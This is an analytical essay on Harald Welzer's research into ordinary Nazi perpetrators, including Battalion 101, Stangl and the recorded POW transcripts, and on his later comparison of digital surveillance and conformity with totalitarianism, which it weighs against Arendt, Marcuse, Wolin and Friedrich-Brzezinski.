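# Harald Welzer's comparison of digital conformity with participation in Nazi Germany

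## What did Welzer find about ordinary people who became perpetrators?

Harald Welzer (born 1958) is a German social psychologist who works on memory, violence and the social effects of climate change. In *Täter* ("Perpetrators", 2005) he asked how ordinary men became mass murderers under National Socialism. In *Die smarte Diktatur* ("The Smart Dictatorship", 2016) he warned that people in democracies were giving up their freedom along with their data. He used ideas from the earlier work to explain part of their compliance. How sound that comparison is depends first on what he found about the perpetrators and how good his evidence was.

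The killers in Welzer's *Täter* belonged mostly to the Einsatzgruppen, mobile units that followed the German army into the Soviet Union, and to police battalions that shot Jews in occupied eastern Europe. *Neuere Täterforschung* (Bajohr 2013) reports that most of the men came from the order police, Germany's regular uniformed force. Welzer held that very few of them were sadists. *Opa, du warst ja doch dabei* (Dückers 2005), a review of the book, says he relied on psychological tests of war criminals, whose profiles hardly differed from those of the general population. Only Rudolf Hess, once Hitler's deputy, stood out as disturbed. The mention of Hess suggests that these were the IQ and Rorschach tests that two American military psychologists gave the prisoners at Nuremberg, which Kühne describes in *Dämonisierung, Viktimisierung, Diversifizierung*. If so, they are indirect evidence at best,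 because those prisoners had helped to run the state and were not the policemen who did the shooting.

Welzer used trial records and biographies to study the policemen themselves. Barbara Ross, in a summary of the book in the Bundestag's web archive, notes that such records exist only for men whom a court called to account. A worse problem, which Welzer later pointed out in *Soldaten* (Neitzel and Welzer, 2011), is that the accounts in investigation files and memoirs are always addressed to someone, such as a prosecutor, and come from people who already know how the war ended.

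Ross reports that Welzer found no feelings of guilt anywhere in the perpetrators' statements. Welzer rejected the idea, common since the 1960s, that they had repressed their guilt, because a person can only repress what he once felt. But a defendant who admits to guilt admits that he knew he was doing wrong, so his silence about guilt is weak evidence that he felt none. Welzer had two better pieces of evidence. After the war the perpetrators did not turn up in psychiatric care in unusual numbers, which shows at least that they coped. And one shooter wrote in his diary, which he did not write for a prosecutor, that nothing stirred in him, "no pity – nothing".

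### Exclusion and shifting baselines

Welzer's explanation starts with what he calls the frame of reference (*Referenzrahmen*), the set of assumptions, roles and norms through which people interpret a situation and decide what is right to do in it. People rely mostly on this frame instead of working out afresh each time what is going on around them, and Neitzel and Welzer stress how much of a relief this is to the individual.

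After 1933, as the regime shut Jews out of German life step by step, most Germans came to share the notion that the Jews were a "problem" which somebody would have to "solve". They could act on this notion without hating anyone. The man who ran the allotment gardens and sent Jews off the site, or the sports official who struck them from the club, could think he was doing his civic duty. Dückers reports that Welzer calls this "particular rationality", meaning conduct that makes good sense only from inside the frame. The majority also gained cohesion by shutting out a minority. Welzer calls the result a community of exclusion, an idea he later applied to life online.

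Welzer uses the term "shifting baselines" for gradual changes in what people consider normal. People miss these changes because they compare each step with the last one, not with the starting point. The history of anti-Jewish policy can illustrate this. In 1933 the regime organised a boycott of Jewish shops and dismissed Jewish civil servants. In 1935 the Nuremberg Laws stripped Jews of full citizenship and forbade them to marry non-Jewish Germans. In November 1938 Nazi gangs burned synagogues, and the police sent some 30,000 Jewish men to concentration camps. In 1941 the mass shootings began in the Soviet Union and deportation trains left German cities. Hardly anyone in 1933 could have imagined accepting these events, but they were a smaller step for people who had already got used to the violence of 1938.

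The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly coined the term "shifting baselines" in 1995 to describe a decline in catches and fish size that had gone unnoticed for generations, according to Earth.Org's *Shifting Baselines and the Elusiveness of Climate Change*. Welzer had adopted the term by 2008, when *Klimakriege* ("Climate Wars") included a section on shifting baselines a few pages before one on what Germans knew about the Holocaust (Welzer, 2008). A review in the weekly Jungle World mentions his example of young fishermen in the Gulf of California, who worried far less about the shrinking stocks than their older colleagues did.

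The idea of shifting baselines comes from fisheries and may not apply to Nazi Germany. Young fishermen accept small catches because they never saw the larger ones. Höhler, explaining the concept for the Swedish university KTH, says the usual yardstick is a lifetime or a generation, about thirty years. The changes under the Nazis took eight years, and many of the policemen had grown up before 1933 and knew the older norms well, so ignorance of the past cannot explain their behaviour. Welzer's argument therefore depends on the same person becoming habituated, and his evidence for that is more anecdotal. Neitzel and Welzer open their chapter on method with a woman who lived near the Gusen concentration camp. She remembered that her horror at how one human being could treat another had somehow subsided, and that people like her had become "relatively cool".

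### Reserve Police Battalion 101

To explain the step to killing, Welzer relied on the historian Christopher Browning, whose *Ordinary Men* (1992) reconstructed the career of a police battalion from Hamburg. Welzer sets out the figures in *Sinn, Mord und Moral*, the printed version of a lecture he gave in 2000. Just under 500 men murdered about 38,000 people and deported another 45,000 to the extermination camp at Treblinka. The men came mainly from the working class and the lower middle class, and their average age was well over thirty. A quarter belonged to the Nazi party, a somewhat higher share than in the general population. Interrogation records survive for 210 of them.

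On the morning of the first massacre, in July 1942, the commander, Major Trapp, explained the task in tears and offered to excuse men from it. Ten or twelve stepped forward, depending on the witness. Browning estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the battalion went on to kill and that the rest refused sooner or later. Welzer writes as if Trapp had made the offer to everybody, but in the passage he quotes from Browning, Trapp makes it to the older reservists. If the other men had no clear way out, comparing the dozen who stepped forward with the whole battalion of 500 understates how willing men were to accept such an offer.

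Browning explained the men's behaviour that morning partly through Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which began at Yale in 1961. Milgram's volunteers believed that they were giving another person increasingly strong electric shocks on an experimenter's instructions. According to Kühne, about two thirds obeyed even when the order plainly clashed with their conscience. Welzer also used experiments of this kind in *Täter*, but in the lecture he was wary of them. He objected that a laboratory situation has none of the extensive social prehistory of a police battalion. He also did not think the men were obeying. Their own commander had just told them that they did not have to shoot, and a distant regime would have had little influence on that choice.

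Welzer thought Trapp's weakness swayed the men. They liked him and did not want to let him down, and his visible suffering under his orders made their own qualms look normal and manageable. They had no experience of what was coming and no clear idea what anyone expected of them. So each man looked along the line, saw that almost nobody was moving, and took this as confirmation that staying put was right. Stepping out meant leaving the dirty work to his comrades and then living among them for an unforeseeable time. This is only a thought experiment, as Welzer openly says, but it is persuasive. He concludes that it is almost surprising that anyone refused.

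The consequences of refusing were social. Defendants often claimed after the war that they had feared being sent to a concentration camp if they refused, but according to Dückers's account of the book, there is no known case of this happening. Kühne adds that refusers usually got other duties and put up with mockery, as long as they described themselves as too weak for the job, which affirmed that the job was right.

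In 2012, after *Täter* appeared, the psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argued that Milgram's volunteers kept going because they identified with the experiment's scientific purpose and believed in it, not simply because they submitted to authority. The volunteers tended to continue when the experimenter appealed to the needs of the study, and to stop when he told them they had no choice. This interpretation fits Welzer's account of Trapp much better than Milgram's own does, because it also explains people's actions mainly by loyalty and a sense of purpose. It also gives perpetrators less of an excuse, since they would have shared the purpose rather than merely obeyed. Kühne notes that the obedience experiments, whatever Milgram intended, helped to excuse the mass of perpetrators by shifting the blame to "the system".

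### Killing as work

Once the shooting had started, it became a job with its own standards. The men learned which weapon and technique to use and how to handle the victims so that the killing went quickly. In Ross's summary, Welzer describes this as a development from craft to industrial labour. The surviving reports discuss at length where to place a shot in the neck and how to stack bodies to save space. The only psychological strain they mention is that of the shooters, for which the remedies were sleep and a decent lunch. Welzer largely rejected the theory that war had brutalised these men beforehand. Most of Battalion 101 had never been in combat before their first massacre, and Browning had already concluded that their brutality was a result of the killing, not its cause.

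Loose orders made matters worse. The destruction of the Jews was only a framework, and the men on the spot had to decide whether to spare Jews who could work, what to do about children, and who counted as a "partisan" or a "looter". They generally interpreted their orders broadly. Because state agencies competed with one another, this discretion gave ambitious men a chance to distinguish themselves, and Welzer suspected that strict rules would have done less damage. Nobody can test that, but men who had to interpret their orders were not mere cogs.

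### Franz Stangl and the wish to be decent

The most original part of Welzer's account concerns morality, and he develops it through the case of Franz Stangl. Stangl, born in 1908, was police chief at the Hartheim killing centre, where the regime murdered disabled people. He then commanded the extermination camp at Sobibor and, until August 1943, the one at Treblinka. In 1971 he gave long interviews to the journalist Gitta Sereny. Welzer rereads them and is struck by the sort of thing that upset Stangl.

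The murder of about a million people did not visibly trouble Stangl. At police school he had learned that a crime needs four elements, one of them free will, and he reasoned that he had committed no crime in the camps because he had not acted of his own free will there. Where he did feel free, he was scrupulous. When a newly arrived Jew complained that a Lithuanian guard had taken his watch in exchange for water and then brought none, Stangl started an inquiry at once, refused to spare an officer who might be involved, and reported the matter to Warsaw. "What is right must remain right," he told Sereny. When she asked what had become of the man who had complained, who was probably dead before the inquiry finished, Stangl said he did not know.

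The testimony of a survivor, Stan Szmajzner, also tormented Stangl. Szmajzner had said that when he was a fourteen-year-old prisoner, Stangl used to bring him sausages on Friday evenings "to celebrate the Sabbath". Stangl came back to this several times, insisting that he had liked the boy and had not been taunting him with pork. He also told a story, as an example of his own kindness, about Blau, a prisoner he had appointed cook. When Blau's eighty-year-old father arrived on a morning transport, Stangl said he could not save the old man, but he let Blau give him a meal and take him to the so-called infirmary to die, instead of to the gas chamber. Blau thanked him with tears in his eyes.

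Sereny saw Stangl as a corrupted man who hid unbearable guilt behind small scruples. Welzer argues instead that Stangl could do the work because, alongside it, he could still see himself as fair and helpful. In Welzer's view, morality therefore helped to produce the readiness to murder instead of restraining it. Other perpetrators fit this pattern. A man from Battalion 101 said he had tried to shoot only children, after his neighbour had shot their mothers, because a child could not live without its mother anyway. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, praised his officers in October 1943 for having remained "decent" among the corpses.

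The interviews are weak evidence about Stangl's state of mind in 1943. He was talking to a journalist more than 25 years later, after his trial, and Sereny's reading fits the same facts, since a man with too much guilt to face might well fixate on sausages. Welzer's best counterevidence is the white riding outfit that Stangl wore to the unloading of the transports. Stangl explained its origins to Sereny without embarrassment, which does not look like a conscience in gradual decay. Himmler's speech is stronger evidence for the general point because it dates from the time and shows that the killers could draw on the ethic of decency while they killed.

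### The recorded prisoners

In 2001 the historian Sönke Neitzel happened upon a better source in the British National Archives, transcripts of conversations among German prisoners of war whom the British had secretly recorded. He later found a collection twice as large in Washington, about 100,000 pages. The men were talking to each other during the war, with no idea that anyone would ever read what they said. Welzer writes that he was electrified. In *Soldaten*, he and Neitzel turned the frame of reference from an idea into a method, which sorts frames into four orders by how specific they are.

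| Order | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Background assumptions that people rarely notice | What counts as good or evil, polite or edible |
| Second | A particular historical setting | The "Third Reich" |
| Third | A concrete chain of events in which people act | Fighting as a soldier in a war |
| Fourth | What the individual brings along | Temperament, biography, felt obligations |

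Neitzel and Welzer analyse the second and third orders. The transcripts contain stories of rape, looting and the shooting of prisoners, told in passing between remarks on scenery and aircraft, and the listeners almost never object. Some of the stories are demonstrably false, such as one man's boast of sinking a transport of children. Neitzel and Welzer use such lies to show what a man could hope to win respect for. They conclude that people do what they believe others expect of them, and that this depends far more on their group and their task than on any world view. The transcripts have their own bias, since the British recorded only the passages that interested them, but they do not share the main defect of the trial files.

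### Conviction, organisation and the men who refused

Daniel Goldhagen, an American political scientist, drew the opposite conclusion from Battalion 101. In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), he argued that Germans had long held an "eliminationist" antisemitism, and that the killers shot Jews because they thought Jews ought to die. Neitzel and Welzer counter that people's attitudes toward Jews did not determine their readiness to kill. Many of the prisoners they studied hated Jews but were outraged by the shootings, while some determined opponents of the Nazis approved of the regime's anti-Jewish policy. Kühl (2014), in *Ganz normale Organisationen*, adds that Goldhagen's explanation cannot account for the many non-German auxiliaries who took part.

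Both points count against Goldhagen's claim of a single cause. Welzer still has to include antisemitism in his explanation, because the belief that the Jews were a problem in need of a solution is central to the frame of reference he describes. Without it, nobody could explain why these men shot Jews in particular. The disagreement is narrower than it looked in the 1990s, and concerns whether the conviction lay in each killer, as Goldhagen argues, or in the assumptions the killers shared, as Welzer argues. Welzer's version seems more plausible given the evidence of Trapp's men, who apparently needed neither hatred nor compulsion to kill.

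Stefan Kühl, a sociologist at Bielefeld, raises a harder objection, that Browning's followers list causes such as group pressure and careerism without weighing them or explaining how they connect. He argues that membership in the police, as an organisation, got men to take part whether they were convinced, coerced, loyal to their comrades or greedy, and that the search for the right motive is therefore largely beside the point. Kühl aims this at Browning, but it also bears on Welzer, especially since Kühl considers "group pressure" too crude a concept for what went on informally inside the battalion. He deliberately leaves out Milgram's experiments because he thinks Holocaust scholars use them too carelessly.

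Welzer could reply that the four orders connect the causes, and that the organisation already has its place in the third order. He could add that an organisation tells its members what to do without making it seem right to them, and that he set out to explain why it seemed right. This is a fair distinction, but it leaves part of the explanation to the organisation, even in his examples of everyday exclusion. The allotment manager and the sports official acted as officers of an association, with rules to apply and a position to keep.

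Welzer's account is still weakest at explaining the men who refused. An essay on the education site Lernen aus der Geschichte observes that group pressure makes participation in violence more likely, but not for everyone, and that research that looks only at perpetrators easily constructs causes after the fact. Finding out what made the difference would require comparing perpetrators with the people who stood by or helped. Neitzel and Welzer admit that they know too little about individuals to explain why one man enjoyed killing and another abhorred it. *Täter* closes with a call to foster autonomy, the capacity to act on one's own judgement against resistance, which Welzer traces to early experiences of attachment and happiness. Dückers thought this ending read like a self-help booklet.

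## How did Welzer apply these findings to digital life?

Welzer's worry about digital life grew out of research he and his colleagues had done on how people hid and rescued those persecuted under National Socialism. He had met some of the Holocaust survivors. In LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Vom Follower zum mündigen Bürger* (2021), a conversation recorded by the state's data protection authority, he recalls the "terrible thought" that these people would have no chance today, because their persecutors would know everything about them in advance. He says this is why he wrote *Die smarte Diktatur*. He uses the ideas from *Täter* to explain why so few people seem to mind.

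### Totalitarianism without a revolution

Welzer had already made the argument in an interview with Hundertvierzehn, the online magazine of his publisher, S. Fischer. The interview probably dates from 2014, because the interviewer mentions a guest article in which Welzer took up the writer Hans Magnus Enzensberger's idea of uncoupling oneself by switching off the phone. In February of that year, Enzensberger (2014) had told newspaper readers in *Defend Yourselves!* to throw their mobile phones away.

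Welzer's premise is that totalitarian regimes always destroy privacy, because it stands in the way of total control. He thought that surveillance was now replacing privacy with total transparency, and he called the result informational or digital totalitarianism. He kept the premise in the later book. *Total vernetzt*, Meixner's lecture on surveillance, quotes that book's statement that privacy is "the central obstacle" to total rule. But even if every totalitarian regime destroys privacy, Welzer needs a further argument to show that every loss of privacy is totalitarian.

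Welzer distinguished digital control from the regimes of the twentieth century, which took power through a revolution or a change of government and used uniforms, marches and massive violence. Their secret police had to work hard to gather information before they could use it against anyone. Now people supply the information themselves through social networks and everyday purchases, and companies only have to "harvest" it while legislators look on. This can happen in what Welzer called peaceful coexistence with the existing state.

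Welzer himself draws the contrast between harvesting and spying, but likening users to the willing participants in *Täter* is a reconstruction, and a weak one. The policemen of Battalion 101 did something terrible to other people, whereas someone who uploads a holiday photograph mostly reveals information about himself. The comparison fits better when users reveal information about others. Ecker, in *Harald Welzer* (2017), a review of *Die smarte Diktatur* for the Austrian librarians' association, points out that users can share material about someone without that person's knowledge. Welzer's contrast also makes the old regimes look more self-sufficient than they were, since the Gestapo relied heavily on denunciations from ordinary Germans.

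In the same interview, Welzer says he had long thought that none of this was so bad as long as the state kept to the rule of law, and that the real trouble would begin with a change of regime. He then began to ask whether the system could change through people's relations with one another while the regime stayed in place. This idea is much bolder than his initial worry about survivors.

In *Die smarte Diktatur*, Welzer argues that freedom needs a police force and courts to guarantee it. He draws this conclusion from an incident when he was a left-wing schoolboy and backed his Beetle into the path of a taxi. The taxi's passenger abused him and his friends as anarchists, and a policeman told the man to stop insulting respectable citizens. Welzer sees the enemies of freedom as friendly people who want to improve the world without asking whether anyone wants them to. He compares them to party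 guests whom everyone assumes someone else invited. The image recalls Trapp's men, who each took his neighbour's stillness as confirmation, though this parallel is inferred.

### Changing standards of privacy

*Autonomie* (2015), which Welzer wrote with the philosopher Michael Pauen, applies more of the earlier vocabulary to the digital world. Its fourth part, on autonomy today, has sections called "Another form of totalitarianism", "Shifting baselines" and "Gleichschaltung", the Nazi term for forcing institutions and associations into line. Others deal with the gradual change of social standards, the disappearance of secrecy, self-surveillance and insurance contracts tied to the customer's behaviour. One takes its scenario from Dave Eggers's novel *The Circle*, about an internet company that wants everybody to be transparent.

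Welzer therefore applied these findings to digital life himself, and he used Nazi terminology to do so. Matching individual steps, such as the boycott of 1933 with the first loyalty card or the first smartphone, is again a reconstruction, and it would be misleading. A government chose each anti-Jewish measure to act against people it regarded as enemies, whereas the digital changes came from many companies and customers, most of whom had no common aim.

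As an account of how norms change, though, the idea of shifting baselines fits digital life rather better than Nazi Germany. Like the young fishermen, and unlike most of the policemen, people who have had a smartphone since childhood never knew the older norm. In his 2019 essay *Digitalisation as the Colonialisation of Our Living Environment*, Welzer writes that most people now eagerly accept forms of measurement and monitoring that they would have condemned only a generation ago. His favourite examples are fitness wristbands and watches. In the conversation with LfDI Baden-Württemberg, he mentions a presenter who learned from his watch in the morning that he had slept better than 94 per cent of other people. Welzer thinks such devices change how people relate to themselves, and is struck that they arrive almost unnoticed.

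Welzer weakens this explanation later in the same conversation. He says people have enough information about what happens to their data and know it isn't good for them, but install the app anyway because they don't care. If he is right, the baseline has not shifted without their noticing, and something else must explain their behaviour, perhaps that they expect no harm. Both accounts could be true if people notice each new intrusion but lose their sense of how serious it is. Welzer doesn't say this, and it would need its own evidence.

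### Justine Sacco and the community of exclusion

Welzer begins his discussion of online shaming with a story from the New York Times Magazine. Justine Sacco, a thirty-year-old communications director at the American internet company IAC, was flying to South Africa on holiday. On the way she posted jokes about other travellers, including a German who she thought needed deodorant. Before boarding her last flight, in London, she wrote, "Going to Africa. Hope I don't get Aids. Just kidding. I'm white!"

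The flight took eleven hours and she slept. By the time she switched on her phone in Cape Town, she was the most discussed person on Twitter worldwide. Strangers had been following her journey under a hashtag about whether she had landed yet, and some went to the airport to photograph her. Her employer called the comment outrageous while she was in the air, and then fired her. Other people dug up and published her old posts. Her South African relatives, who had fought for years against apartheid, were hurt by what she had written.

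Welzer describes the Sacco case as a trial that began without the accused. The crowd passed its verdict online, and the punishment followed in real life. In his view, a virtual readiness for violence became a real one when people went to the airport, although by his own account they only wanted a picture. He also says that Sacco lost her entire social existence in those few hours. That fairly describes how it must have felt, but it proved too strong, because in 2018 she went back to work for a company in the IAC group.

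This transfer is also Welzer's own, since a later section of the same chapter is titled "The community of exclusion". The strongest point in its favor is that Sacco's pursuers probably thought they were behaving well. They were punishing what they took to be racism, could feel as dutiful as the sports official in *Täter*, and had the pleasure of doing it together. However, they attacked her for something she had written, while the Nazis persecuted Jews for being Jewish. The German community of exclusion also lasted for years because the state kept enforcing its boundary, whereas Sacco's pursuers had no law behind them and moved on to somebody else.

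Stefan Brink, the data protection commissioner who interviewed Welzer for LfDI Baden-Württemberg, describes a less famous case that may be more troubling. Employers decided whom to dismiss by analysing messages between staff to find out who was at the centre of the company's communication and who was at its edge. People whose emails their colleagues opened late, or deleted unread, were dismissed first. Brink calls this flagrantly illegal. The employers turned mild, informal exclusion into formal exclusion, and nobody in the office had to hate anybody or even know what was happening. The case also supports Kühl's point about perpetrators, that organisations can produce results which no individual motive explains.

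### The burden of freedom

To explain why people comply, Welzer draws mainly on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, whose *Escape from Freedom* appeared in 1941, and the political theorist Hannah Arendt. Both saw that freedom is also a burden, because free people have to make decisions and take responsibility for them. In the Hundertvierzehn interview, Welzer uses this idea to explain why totalitarian systems have found so much support in modern times. In his earlier work, the frame of reference relieved people of this burden in a similar way. In digital life, the relief comes as convenience. People get recommendations from their devices on how far to walk, what to eat and which car to buy, and many are glad not to have to think about it.

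Welzer finds this a pitiful bargain. He says the Russian revolutionaries at least promised a new and liberated human being, while Silicon Valley promises a slightly more comfortable life. But if the reward is so small, it is odd that the wish for it would resemble the longing that drove people to Hitler. Someone who lets a thermostat set the temperature may just want to save attention for more important decisions. Welzer accepts this kind of delegation elsewhere. He told Brink that people with sound judgement deliberately and rightly hand over part of their autonomy, for instance when they leave the use of force to the police.

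*Autonomie* opens with cases including those of Sarah O., who chose to give up her freedom and submit to a repressive regime, and Ina K., who risked her life to save someone else's but would have regarded this as the obvious thing to do. Pauen and Welzer conclude that Sarah O. acted autonomously in order to conform, and that Ina K. would not have thought of herself as autonomous at all. By that standard, we can't tell just from people's willingness to hand over their data whether they have lost their autonomy or used it.

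In the interview, Welzer said that anyone who lets a smartphone order sausage before they are hungry wants not only relief but also somebody else to run their life. He admitted that he could no longer explain this psychologically.

### Why nobody could hide

Welzer told Hundertvierzehn that even in the Third Reich, a largely conformist society under violent control, thousands of people survived because others could conceal them, but that today "nobody would escape". This argument does not draw on Fromm or *Täter*.

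Welzer's example in *Die smarte Diktatur* is Cioma Schönhaus, to whose memory he dedicated the book. Schönhaus, a young Jewish graphic artist, lived underground in Berlin and forged identity papers for other people in hiding. He escaped to Switzerland by bicycle in 1943. His forgeries could work because a policeman in the street had little except the document to check. If the photograph matched and the stamp looked right, the bearer could walk on.

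A modern patrol could compare the face or fingerprints of a person in hiding with a database. Phone records could reveal who had been in touch with him and was therefore likely to be sheltering him. Card payments could show that a household had started buying food for one more person. Welzer's most important point is that all this information builds up while nobody is in danger or has a reason to be careful, so a person who later has to disappear can't take it back. He says survival requires conspiracy and secrecy, and that these are gone before the persecution starts.

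This is the best argument in Welzer's digital work, although "nobody" goes too far. In the same interview he calls cash and face-to-face conversation bridgeheads that people must on no account give up, so some gaps were still open. Ecker is more careful, saying that gaps like those that existed even in Nazi Germany and under Stalin have become harder to find. She adds that much of the data that companies and intelligence services combine is wrong. Such errors could help a fugitive, but they could just as easily lead the police to an innocent person. Encrypted messages would also give helpers protection that Schönhaus never had. Hiding places have always depended on neighbours keeping quiet too, and whether they do depends more on courage than on technology.

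### Three claims

Welzer tends to run together three claims that need quite different evidence:

1. Digital infrastructure would make a future persecuting regime far more dangerous.
2. A totalitarian change is already under way, without a change of regime.
3. The psychology of participation explains why people go along with it.

The story of Schönhaus supports only the claim about a future regime. That claim is conditional, so it can be true even if no such regime comes to power and present-day Germany is entirely free. Welzer leads up to it by writing that the Holocaust was a product of modernity and that people always commit inhumanity with the means of their time.

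*Die smarte Diktatur* takes its title from Welzer's claim that the change is already happening. He writes that a new type of dictatorship is emerging and that freedom will end unless people fight it. The sixth chapter has a section on "eight transition zones into the totalitarian", so he evidently pictures the transition as gradual. Much of his argument, however, is economic. Corporations and rich individuals gain power from their capital and data, resources become scarcer, and the result is a "neo-feudalism" in which the weak have simply been unlucky. This argument can be convincing without the comparison to Nazi Germany. Ecker, who was disappointed by the book, objects that democracies faced such pressures long before computers, and that Welzer strays too far into the environment and the Third World.

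Welzer's psychological explanation of why people drift into accepting surveillance could also be right even if their society never becomes totalitarian. Conversely, a society might lose its freedom because its citizens had no practical alternative to a handful of companies, whatever they felt about it.

### Welzer's position after 2016

By 2019 Welzer had turned to another historical comparison, likening Google, Facebook and Airbnb to the colonial powers in the essay on colonialisation. Their promises to make the world a better place remind him of missionaries, and he notes that nobody consulted the natives or today's citizens. He thinks the most successful trick of colonial rule was to persuade the ruled that they were inferior, and that digital companies do the same when they treat people as deficient and in need of optimisation. He extends this criticism to the term "artificial intelligence",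 arguing that people built computers, began to describe their own brains as computers, and now understand themselves on the model of something they made.

This comparison has an advantage over the older one because it identifies who gains and what they take. It also fits because the companies are mostly foreign to the countries whose data they collect. But colonial powers conquered by force, while users can at least decline to sign up, so the new analogy has much the same problem with violence as the old one.

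In the essay, Welzer still used the word "totalitarianism", but only for China, which he expected to have a system of "perfect behavioural monitoring" by 2020. That forecast was wrong, as China had blacklists and a patchwork of local trials by then, but no single score for all its citizens.

Around the beginning of the pandemic, Futurzwei, the foundation Welzer directs, became home to a Council for Digital Ecology, whose scholars from computing, media studies, economics and the social sciences treat digitalisation as something a democracy can shape. Welzer's tone changed accordingly. In September 2021 he told LfDI Baden-Württemberg that he would perhaps no longer put the thesis of *Die smarte Diktatur* so dramatically, and that he was far from saying "we now live in a totalitarian society". He admitted that parts of the book were not very nuanced, because he had wanted to show a potential.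 He now called digital technology a tool. An algorithm that recognises tumours has the same basic construction as one that recognises faces, and a free society can decide to use only the first.

He had thus largely withdrawn the claim that totalitarianism had already arrived, but he still held that a society without any privacy would be totalitarian, and he still warned about a future regime. In the same conversation he repeated the argument from hiding and praised Andreas Eschbach's novel *NSA*, which imagines Nazi Germany with an internet. He also said that Hitler and Stalin would have greatly envied China's system.

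His explanation of compliance had also changed. Brink remarked that employees complain quickly when they suspect their boss of reading their emails but shrug at what platforms do. Welzer answered that employees can see who has power over them, whereas on a platform the relationship is diffuse and people ask what Google could possibly do to them. This is plausible, but it differs from his explanation in *Täter*. People in Nazi Germany knew who held power, and most went along anyway.

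More recently Welzer has turned to the question of judgement. DIGITAL X's *Harald Welzer*, a speaker profile for a German business event in 2026, lists artificial intelligence among his topics. His central question, according to the profile, is whether democracy is losing citizens who can make informed judgements. The profile also includes a concern about how digital media affect young people's brains, and the question of whether this is the greatest experiment in human history. The concern with judgement goes back to the plea for autonomy at the end of *Täter*. The profile doesn't mention National Socialism or totalitarianism, but a conference organiser's advertisement is weak evidence that he has dropped the comparison. He last clearly used it in the 2021 conversation, to warn about what a dictatorship could do with the technology.

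## Can control be totalitarian without terror?

Welzer uses "totalitarian" to describe how far control reaches into people's lives, more than the methods it uses. If informers, raids and camps were only a way to intrude on private life, then a system that does so with data doesn't need them and can be totalitarian without terror.

Hannah Arendt's work partly supports this argument, though she would have rejected its conclusion. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951, later expanded), she wrote that tyrants had always driven people out of public life, but that totalitarian rulers destroyed private life as well. She also described how the Okhrana, the tsarist secret police, tracked suspects. It wrote each suspect's name in a red circle on a large card, added circles for the suspect's friends and their acquaintances, and had to stop when the card was full. She thought the police of a totalitarian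 state dreamed of a map on the office wall that would show at a glance who knew whom and how well, which she called difficult but not impossible to make. The contact data of a large social network now come close to such a map.

Most of Welzer's evidence for his premise of total control is about total knowledge, which doesn't control anybody until someone uses it for that purpose. A supermarket chain that knows everything a family eats still can't tell the family where to live or whom to vote for.

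Welzer argues that the new form of control needs no revolution, because "the dissolution of democracy takes place within the framework of democracy". Hesse, a computer scientist in Munich, quotes this line from *Die smarte Diktatur* with approval in *Das Zerstörungspotenzial von Big Data und Künstlicher Intelligenz für die Demokratie* (2020). He adds that commercial rulers are largely invisible and therefore almost impossible to attack, and he thinks their power is subtler than a totalitarian state's but at least as effective. He offers no measure of effectiveness, and it is hard to think of one that would support his claim. Soviet citizens could not escape the secret police the way people can leave a platform, even if leaving sometimes has serious drawbacks.

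### Marcuse and Wolin

Herbert Marcuse, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis, took terror out of the definition of totalitarianism before Welzer did. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he argued that advanced industrial society tends to be totalitarian. Alongside the "terroristic political coordination" of society, he described a "non-terroristic economic-technical coordination" that works by manipulating people's needs. He thought this could coexist with several parties and a free press, as long as no effective opposition to the system as a whole could arise. In his view, people who find their soul in their car and hi-fi set have little reason to oppose it. Welzer's account of convenience is similar.

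Marcuse's test sounds empirical, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Four years after the book appeared, students were in revolt across the western world, and many of them were reading Marcuse. If he had answered that they changed nothing essential, he would have been treating both contentment and protest as evidence of control. In the digital case, the European Union's data protection regulation has applied since 2018, and in 2023 the Irish regulator used it to fine Meta 1.2 billion euros. One may think this too little, but it shows that opposition has had some effect.

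The American political philosopher Sheldon Wolin (1922–2015) stayed closer to the historical regimes but reversed several of their features. Wolin (2022), in *Umgekehrter Totalitarismus*, the German edition of a book first published in English in 2008, writes mainly about the United States. Rainer Mausfeld's introduction to that edition explains that Wolin saw two drives toward unlimited power there, one directed abroad and one at home, where the state and large corporations were growing together. The result at home was "managed democracy". Elections are formally free, but governments have learned to control them, voters have become as predictable as consumers, and the people cannot change the state's aims. The Nazis kept their population mobilized, whereas Wolin's citizens retreat into apathy and entertainment, and nobody seems to be oppressing them.

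This precedent is less useful to Welzer than it looks. The instruments of control Wolin describes are campaign money, lobbying and the mass media, so his argument hardly depends on the loss of privacy. His account also still relies on fear, though not on terror. He argues that the "war on terror" gave Americans a faceless enemy who might strike anywhere, and that their anxiety led them to accept an executive without limits. The smartphone users Welzer describes are not anxious at all. The name is also a problem, because a theorist who reverses this many features of totalitarianism should explain why he still uses the word.

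### Arendt's answer and the six features

Arendt wrote in 1953 that "the essence of totalitarian rule is terror". Pyta (2006), in *Die Herausforderungen der neueren Holocaustforschung für die Totalitarismustheorie*, traces the sentence to her contribution to a volume for her teacher Karl Jaspers. He explains that she saw the outward compulsion of terror working together with the inward compulsion of an ideology that claimed to explain the whole world.

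A tyrant terrorises his opponents and can relax once he has beaten them. Arendt observed that totalitarian terror grew after the opposition had gone, and that it struck people for belonging to a race or class rather than for anything they had done. This bears directly on Welzer's argument, because it means that terror did more than collect information and a more efficient way of collecting it could not replace terror. Even the map on the office wall mattered to her because it might let the police make a person vanish together with everyone who remembered him.

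Hannah Arendt applied the word "totalitarian" strictly. In a 1966 preface, she argued that the Soviet Union after Stalin was no longer totalitarian in the full sense, although it still had censors and a large secret police. By that standard, no democracy where Google operates is close to totalitarian. Welzer could reasonably object that a definition that fits only two regimes, for a few years each, is useless as a warning.

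In *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), the political scientists Carl Joachim Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski listed six features that they thought belonged together. Their list is easier to apply, and the table compares its features with those of a present-day democracy such as Germany.

| Feature | A democracy with large data-collecting platforms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An official ideology covering all of life | Companies promise a better world, but nobody has to profess belief in it | Absent |
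| A single mass party, usually under one leader | Parties compete, and governments lose elections | Absent |
| A system of terror run by party and secret police | Authorities can demand data from companies, but courts can stop them and citizens can sue | Absent |
| A near-complete monopoly of mass communication | A few companies decide what most people see, but they compete with each other and with the press | Partly met |
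| A near-complete monopoly of weapons | The state has one | Met |
| Central direction of the whole economy | Platforms set terms for sellers and app developers, but nobody plans production | Mostly absent |

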